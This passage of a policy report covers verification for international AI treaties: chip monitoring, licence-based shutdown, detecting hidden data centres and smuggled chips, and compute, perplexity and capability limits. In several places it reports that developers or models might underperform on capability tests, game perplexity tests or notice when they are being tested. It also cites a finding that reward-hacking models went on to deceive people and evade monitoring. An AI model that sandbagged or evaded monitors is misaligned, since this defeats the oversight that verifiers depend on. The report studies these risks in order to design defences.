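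Other researchers can test their own methods at Lucid Computing's site in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers them free access to a production data centre if they commit to publishing the outcome, but the site has only one cabinet so far, and Lucid does not guarantee that any AI chips will be available.

Attestation is closer to commercial use because the hardware it needs is already on sale. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the main AI services of Amazon and Google do not let customers obtain attested answers from a model, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a feature. It estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required attestation. That estimate is for companies obeying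 their own government's regulator, but a treaty would also have to work against a government that helped its companies cheat.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust any chip. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed certain rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the model or the data. However, producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this overhead the problem that better hardware can most directly address. In its comparison of methods, attestation is fast but requires trust in the chipmaker, while replaying checkpoints takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance. Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature.

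### Equipment that neither side trusts

Both sides have reason to distrust the monitoring equipment. The verifier may suspect that the data centre's owner has tampered with it, or that someone planted a flaw in it during manufacture. The owner may suspect that it will be used to steal model weights or sabotage the chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest vetting the equipment jointly. Both sides would use the same simple, published design, oversee production, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. Cameras and tamper-evident cases would protect the devices after installation. The verifier would supply and run the trusted cluster's computers, while the owner would control the room around them, search people as they left and block radio signals. Only an agreed answer, perhaps a single "pass" or "fail", could leave the room.

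Cankaya doubts that two rival states can ever trust the same complex chip, and urges researchers to give that goal a much lower priority. Nuclear arms-control engineers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Some alterations made during manufacture are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

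Under Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts only its own machines and uses them to check the other's. The verifier's tap sends hashes of the traffic along an optical fibre, where a glass splitter gives the owner a copy of the signal. The splitter has no electronics, and both sides can inspect it. The owner calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. Before the signal leaves the building, the owner's equipment retransmits it with different timing, which removes any message hidden in the light or its original timing. A second splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the hashes went out unchanged.

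This is close to what Daley wanted after studying the missile treaties, because the inspected side can see exactly what the monitors collect and pass on. It could also be fairly cheap. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, whose gateway uses the same principle, expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million.

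The method suits taps because a hash is easy to calculate, but the trusted cluster has to run entire AI models. Each side would therefore need powerful machines there, and a flaw could go unnoticed in many more places. A malicious machine could also leak a little information through each deliberate fault, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults. Cross-checking reduces the need for joint vetting, but guards and inspectors would still have to check that nobody had rewired the building.

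### Who holds the off switch

The same technology could enforce a treaty as well as verify it. A chip could be designed to slow down or stop unless it regularly received a digitally signed licence, and the licensing authority could refuse to renew the licences of a state that broke the rules. But this mechanism would be as open to abuse as the shutdown switches that MIRI suggests. Baker and colleagues therefore advise caution and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

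The effect of shared approval depends on whether the parties must agree to keep the chips running or to stop them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals under which a large training run can start only with a cryptographic signature from every party. The United States and China could then each stop the other's training by withholding a signature. If both had to sign an order to shut chips down, a country accused of a violation could block the order by refusing to sign, as it could under MIRI's voting rules. One compromise would give keys to the two powers and three neutral states, and let any three of the five order a shutdown. Neither power could then order or block a shutdown alone, but both would have to trust the neutral states to judge fairly and keep their keys safe.

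The length of the licence matters too. If the 10,000 chips in the earlier example had 30-day licences, a state that expelled the inspectors on the first day could still do 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. With one-day licences, it could do about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the limit. But one-day licences would leave an honest owner exposed to any breakdown or cyberattack that interrupted the supply of licences.

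All these designs assume that the owner cannot break the lock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that remote enforcement through hardware is "highly speculative" and "unproven". A state could also practise on its own chips in secret until it found a way to remove the lock.

Baker and colleagues offer a less threatening version, in which a few of the owner's own chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would learn about every licence but could not refuse one. The owner could keep spare licensing chips in a secure place in case of sabotage. This version has no automatic punishment, so the other parties would have to respond to a violation in some other way. It is the version rival governments are most likely to accept, because neither would be giving the other the power to shut down its data centres.

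## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

Suppose inspectors could see everything that happened at every declared data centre, but had only a one-in-five chance of finding an undeclared one. Anyone who wanted to cheat would build an undeclared data centre, and better monitoring of the declared ones would not improve the odds of finding it. Someone with a small hidden site could also use the monitored sites to help train a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that a developer using reinforcement learning could generate a model's practice attempts openly on 95 per cent of its chips and update the weights secretly on the other 5 per cent.

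*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres or training runs. The first five in the table can be used without the suspected state's permission. The three kinds of inspection require its permission, and the last two methods require rules on how companies design chips.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a cheat might avoid it |
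|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling equipment, waste heat, deliveries | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Keep the team small and the secrecy strict |
| Energy monitoring | Heavy use of electricity | Put the data centre inside a power station |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | Make chips at home, or use old ones |
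| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Use shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Undeclared or altered chips | Hide hardware and doctor the logs |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory can make | Hide some of the production |
| AI developer inspections | Unapproved code and training | Hide the code, or work in an organisation not registered as a developer |
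| Chip location tracking | Chips in the wrong place | Alter the chip or fake its location |
| Reporting by the chip itself | Forbidden uses | Alter the chip's built-in software |

### What satellites and power records can find

Cooling equipment is the best visible clue that a building is a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how this clue becomes less useful as the site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning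 units.

The next table converts these sizes into electricity demand. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per H100, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. Cooling the building would add to both figures. The training times assume that each chip achieves 40 per cent of 990 TFLOP/s, as in the earlier example of compute accounting.

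| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | Time to do 10^24 FLOP | Time to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

Published estimates of the chance of detecting a covert AI project are scarce. The closest is a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from the researcher Joshua Clymer. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This single study did not test deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public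 researchers can, but there is little public evidence of how much smaller.

The detection limit depends on power and cooling, but a treaty would be concerned with computation, and the power needed for a given amount of computation is falling. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. Two years of progress at that rate would cut the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents from 10 MW to about 4 MW, a range in which the software failed to find any data centres, new or old.

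Electricity records could help reveal an undeclared data centre, because data centres tend to draw the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. To get the records, foreign investigators would need the local power company's cooperation or a spy inside it. A government could also power a data centre off the grid, for example with a naval reactor. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100 chips.

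Data centres could also be put underwater to release their heat out of sight. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether anyone could build them at the scale needed for frontier training, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience of building them, so a government that hired one would add potential informants. Investigators might confirm a suspicion about an underground site with sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but they would first need to know where to put the sensors.

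### Counting chips from the factory

A search for chips can start from a handful of known factories. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. Inspectors could therefore compare the number of chips produced with the number installed at declared sites, and search for any that are unaccounted for.

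Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

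A million chips could fill ten hidden sites of 100,000 each. To rule out a single site of 10,000, investigators would have to account for 99.95 per cent of all the chips in the world. Breakages make that harder, because an owner could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that operators at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of their AI chips a year. If that rate applied everywhere, owners would replace about 91,000 chips a year. MIRI's draft treaty guards against false reports of breakage by requiring supervised destruction.

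Customs and financial records can show chips going to places that have no declared use for them, but smugglers have evaded both. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites press reports of a Shenzhen vendor arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million, and of more than 8,000 AI chips reaching Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If those 8,000 chips used as much electricity as H100s and were all in one building, they would draw about 8 to 10 MW, which is around the smallest load the satellite software could find.

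*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, calls the diversion of chips to China and other unauthorised countries "indisputable" but says nobody knows the exact volume. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a crackdown as almost impossible because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, has so few resources. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

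Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald say the alleged method was to fill a facility with dummy servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers after the real ones had left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that machines work and that nobody has tampered with the labels. A stronger test would be to verify the identity of a sample of the chips using their cryptographic keys. Inspectors could also name a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby embassy. Video inspections cost less than visits, but a cheat could use AI to fake the live video.

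Banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, and exporters can now use software to search company records for hidden owners. These checks are better suited to catching private smugglers than governments, because a state that buys chips from its own factories with a secret military budget doesn't have to go through customs or a foreign bank.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues thought that chip location tracking needed further hardware research. Two years later, Avellar and Grunewald judged that manufacturers could introduce one form of it in about a year. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the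 chip is at most

200 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres away.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 800 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Even a radio link, which could carry the signal at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, would only extend the limit to 1,200 kilometres. A reply after 30 milliseconds is ambiguous, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow connection in Singapore.

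Engineers can estimate a chip's position by combining the signal delays to several landmarks, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that this method is harder to fool than GPS, though it is less precise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts its typical precision at the level of a country.

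A more effective way to cheat would be to extract the chip's secret key, which would let another device in Singapore answer for a chip in China. Taking over a landmark server would also work. Chips cannot reply while they are being shipped, so the system would not detect a theft in transit until the chip failed to appear at its destination. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little for an industry that sells billions of dollars' worth of chips.

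Researchers have already built a rough prototype of chip tracking for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

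Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the act would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip-export measures for the final bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

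The Act might not lead to delay-based checks even if it becomes law. As Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require some mechanism and lets it choose periodic audits over delay-based checks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for audits that were not random. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could make chips less secure. Supporters reply that the bill does not require a kill switch, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the clause stating this.

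Export control is also an easier problem than an AI treaty. American officials only need to know whether a chip is in China. Treaty inspectors looking for a hidden site inside China would need to know which building the chip was in, so they would want a landmark at or near every declared data centre. They would also have to persuade Chinese manufacturers to put the feature in their own chips. A cheat would disconnect the chips in a hidden site, and inspectors would then have to find out which of the chips that had stopped responding had failed and which had moved. For export controls, CSET similarly recommends using the checks to generate leads for physical inspections.

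### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Baker and colleagues' three personnel layers rely on how hard it is to keep a large group of people quiet. Whistleblower programmes would show employees some of what their employer had declared, so that they could recognise a false declaration, and would give them a confidential way to report it. Inspectors would interview staff on a narrow list of topics and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence services would use informants, hacking and intercepted messages, without the suspected state's cooperation.

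These methods need little new technology, and AI projects have involved many people who could report a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. AI agents that can do research make small teams more practical, although a secret project would still need people to build and maintain its data centre.

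Auditors working inside known companies might also learn of a secret project. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in August 2026, proposes placing auditors throughout frontier labs, where they could use the screen recordings and job logs that most companies already keep. The auditors would see little of a project run elsewhere, but they might notice if leading researchers left for an employer that nobody would name.

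Money can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and in one case involving Merrill Lynch the awards came to $83 million. But an engineer who exposes a secret government project risks more than losing a job. The engineer would need a way to contact inspectors that the state could not monitor, and each government would have to change its secrecy laws so that reporting a violation to a foreign inspector was not espionage. MIRI's draft offers asylum to researchers and their families, but to be useful the offer would also have to include money and a new identity, and be certain before the engineer spoke. Someone would also have to get the family out of the country.

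Whistleblowing is hardest in coercive states, which can block most of these steps by confiscating passports, monitoring phones and punishing relatives who stay behind. If fear cut each person's chance of reporting from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that anyone in the team of 287 would report would be only 25 per cent. Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that hid Soviet biological weapons work, operated for about 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person. If inspectors met everyone, the government could not tell who had talked, though it could still leave the secret team off the list. A whistleblower scheme would therefore probably expose more cheating in the United States than in China, as American negotiators would know.

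### How much the methods add up to

Suppose three independent methods each have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a hidden site. The chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so together they have about a 78 per cent chance of detecting it. That would be enough to deter the cheat in the first example near the start, where the chance of detection and punishment had to exceed 40 per cent, but not a state that expected a permanent advantage from superintelligence, where it had to exceed 90 per cent.

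Real methods tend to miss the same cheats. Suppose half of all cheats are careless and half are careful, and each method catches 70 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones. Each method still catches 40 per cent of cheats on average, but the three together now catch only 62 per cent (97 per cent of the careless ones and 27 per cent of the careful ones). A government with underground bunkers, its own power plants and a strong counterintelligence service would be among the careful ones.

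Investigators would also need to find a hidden site early, while the government was still collecting chips or building, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do 10^24 FLOP in three days. Attempts at concealment can help investigators at that stage, because hiding a site takes more people and more unusual purchases. For example, a data centre under a mountain is harder to see than one in a field, but more contractors know about it.

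The chip count will become less useful as China makes more of its own AI chips, unless China admits inspectors to its factories. Dispersed computing weakens satellite searches, since 100 ordinary-looking containers with 100 chips each can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. Tracking chips from the factory and talking to staff would still work against dispersed sites. Military bases are a problem for every method because they already have guards, large power supplies and secret budgets, and their owners have legitimate reasons to keep inspectors out.

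A government that found a hidden site might be unable to prove it. Wasil and colleagues note that classified intelligence is a poor basis for open discussion between states, because revealing the evidence can expose the source. Commercial satellite images don't have this problem, since anyone can buy and check them. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used them to show new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. But a photograph of a tunnel entrance does not show whether there are AI chips inside. The accuser could give the location to inspectors, as intelligence services have done with the IAEA. For this to work, the treaty would have to let inspectors in without the accused state's consent.

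## Choosing a limit: computation, test results or perplexity

Inspectors with access to a data centre still need a rule for telling legal AI development from illegal development. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

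Westover and Sheffield's proposal in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) is for companies, but a treaty would also need a measure, and rival governments would have to be able to check it. A government can estimate the range of a rival's missile by tracking its test flights, but to measure a rival's AI model it would need access to the chips or the model itself, preferably before the model was finished and could be copied. Westover and Sheffield also want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and that experts would mostly apply in the same way.

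### How perplexity works

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for good results on tasks such as writing code. Perplexity measures the model after the first stage. A tester runs the model through a text it has not seen and records the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

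perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N].

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one eighth, the natural logarithm of each probability is about −2.08, so the perplexity is exp(2.08) = 8. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a treaty that used perplexity as its limit would ban models that scored below a certain number.

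Developers often quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose only from 37 to 47 per cent. A limit on loss would therefore need a very precise test.

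In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues for using perplexity. Most AI techniques, Pachocki argues, harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the key thing to track. But no point on the perplexity scale marks human-level ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score.

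### Who would hold the test text

Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of its training data. This lets it track its own progress, but a rival could not repeat the test without seeing the code. A developer that chose its own text could also choose text that made its models look weak.

Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit they would want a poor score. Suppose a treaty bans models with a loss below 0.80, and a developer has one that scores 0.76. If the developer knew the test text, it could train the model to predict one token in 25 badly, with a loss of 2 on those tokens. The average would rise to 0.81, and the model would pass with its other abilities largely intact. An accidental leak would have the opposite effect. A compliant model with a loss of 0.85 would score about 0.77 if it had memorised a tenth of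 the text, and would appear to break the rule.

A neutral body could hold the text, or each government could supply half of it. Testers could run the test in a trusted cluster like the one for checking training runs, which would hide the text from the developer and the weights from the testers. Another option is to write the text only after the developer has submitted a hash of the finished weights. Some texts are harder to predict than others, so the testers would also have to run an older model on each new text for comparison. Negotiators would have to agree on the mix of English, Chinese and computer code, because a model may predict one much better than another.

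A developer could still submit an earlier, weaker version of its model, so verifiers would need to link the model they tested to the records of the training run.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan thanked Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's data, released Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Each company had used its own code as the test text, so their scores cannot be compared directly, though the trends can.

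Anthropic's loss curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model on the company's capability index. A treaty that required testing only when companies released models would not have covered it.

Kaplan objects mainly that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

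| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by this index. Most of the tests in the index are internal to Anthropic, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, so OpenAI could not reproduce the scores.

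Public evidence supports the same conclusion, though. The research organisation's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at roughly the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It started falling again with GPT-5.3. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025, but would catch more of it now.

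Kaplan also argues that developers could shift their scores by changing how they train a model or format the test. The way a company divides text into tokens also affects perplexity. Suppose a model gives each of the 1,000 tokens in a passage a probability of one eighth, for a perplexity of 8. If another company's software divides the same passage into 800 tokens, an equally good model would have a perplexity of 8^(1,000/800), or about 13.5. Testers could solve this particular problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

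The last objection is that a treaty limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers possibly more dangerous. Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring (recounted in 极客慢生活, 2026, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*). Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would cover more of the danger but give rivals more numbers to dispute.

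### Limits on computation

A limit on FLOP needs no secret text. Verifiers can estimate the computation from the chips during a run, with the errors described earlier, and can stop the run before the forbidden model exists. But the limit becomes less effective as better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computation.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is almost a threefold gain each year. It measured performance by perplexity, so its estimate leaves out most of what reinforcement learning has added since. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) combined many benchmarks and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

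MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a legal run could produce a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With sixfold gains each year, the figure would be 3.6 × 10^25. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months to list Novichoks. If an AI treaty took as long to revise its limit, algorithms would have improved about sixfold at the slower rate and 20-fold at the faster one.

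Lowering the limit on a fixed schedule would avoid that delay, but smaller runs are easier to hide. To offset two years of sixfold annual gains, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A hidden container with 100 H100-equivalents could then exceed the limit in eight days instead of ten months.

Frontier models may already need less computation than outsiders assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

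backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on verifying computation. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which investigators might fail to find, could do 10^26 FLOP in ten months. A reply to the post pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. A secret project would also need Anthropic's algorithms, and chips for the experiments that come before a successful run. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

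Westover and Sheffield would therefore limit all the computation a company spends on improving AI, including experiments, rather than the size of each training run. This could slow the algorithmic progress that weakens other FLOP limits. They would count doubtful cases as capability work but exempt some safety research and product development. A rival would then have to check the purpose of each job as well as its size, much as inspectors would under the Biological Weapons Convention's ban.

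### Capability tests

OpenAI's policy chief asked Congress in September for "capability-based" safety rules (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Rules based on what a model can do address the danger most directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. If the group with the model does much better, the model is dangerous regardless of its perplexity or how much computation its training used.

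However, tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. When researchers published MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, in 2020, the best model scored 43.9 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93 per cent. A treaty that set its limit at 95 per cent on MMLU would never stop anyone. Negotiators would need a way to replace old tests without reopening the whole agreement.

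A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose. If the limit is 50 correct answers out of 100, a model that can solve 60 needs to fail only 11 of those deliberately to score 49 and stay under the limit. Those failures could look just like ordinary mistakes. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

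An AI model might deliberately score badly without its developer's knowledge. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a recent model usually considered whether it might be in an alignment test. This doesn't show that the model hid its abilities, and tests of alignment differ from tests of capability. But a treaty would give both developers and models a reason to keep scores low, so a low score would be weaker evidence of a model's abilities than a high one. Verifiers could train the model further on similar tasks to bring out hidden abilities, but they would need more time and access to its weights.

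Verifiers could test checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model, but some abilities appear only after reinforcement learning or when the model gets better tools.

A treaty would probably work best if it used a low FLOP threshold to decide which runs verifiers watch, and capability tests to decide whether those runs may continue. Perplexity could give early warning that pretraining had improved faster than the FLOP count suggested.

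| Limit | What it measures | When verifiers can check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | Arithmetic used in training | Before the run from the declared plan, then during it from the chips | Better algorithms produce stronger models under the same limit |
| Perplexity | How well a pretrained model predicts text | At checkpoints during pretraining and at the end of it | It misses gains from reinforcement learning, and depends on the text and the scoring method |
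| Capability tests | What a model can do, or help people do | At checkpoints, but most reliably after training | Models may underperform, and old tests stop distinguishing strong models |

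## Certifying countries and auditing AI companies

A government will accept the result of a capability test only if it trusts the people who ran the test. Foreign inspectors could run the tests, but they might learn how the model works. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed keeping most foreign inspectors out of the companies. Each government would license and inspect its own AI developers, and a new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify that the government was doing this properly. Certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones.

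The plan leaves out anything a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work.

### One country's path through certification

A country that wants to join first adopts the international minimum standards in its own law and sets up a regulator. As Trager and colleagues sketch it, the regulator would license models trained with more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10^24 FLOP), the companies that train them, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP.

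A Chilean developer would have to describe its training data, methods and hardware before it started training a model, and then test the model for dangers or have a third party do so. Data centres could not sell computing power to anyone without a licence. If Chile could not afford enough specialists, it could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but Chilean authorities would still impose the penalties.

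IAIO examiners would then check whether Chile's laws met the standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. If Chile passed, its companies could sell AI products in other certified countries. Certified countries would refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips. Even if Chile were certified, exporters could still refuse to sell it chips for other reasons.

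Suppose a Chilean company trains a large model without a licence and the regulator does nothing. The proposal leaves the procedure for withdrawing a certificate largely open, but aviation offers an example. When auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) find a serious gap in a country's oversight, they can record a "Significant Safety Concern", and other countries may help to fix it. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. If Chile rejected such help, the IAIO could withdraw the country's certificate, and other members would restrict trade with it.

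A stricter version would require every member to write these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. The penalty would then follow automatically unless governments acted to stop it, much as snapback restored sanctions on Iran. This raises q, the chance that punishment follows detection in the earlier calculation. But Trager and colleagues warn that if one or two large markets left, other members might follow and the stricter version could collapse.

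### Aviation, shipping and financial crime

The proposal borrows from three existing systems. In each, an international body examines countries, and other countries or markets penalize any country that gets a bad result.

| | Aviation | Shipping | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|
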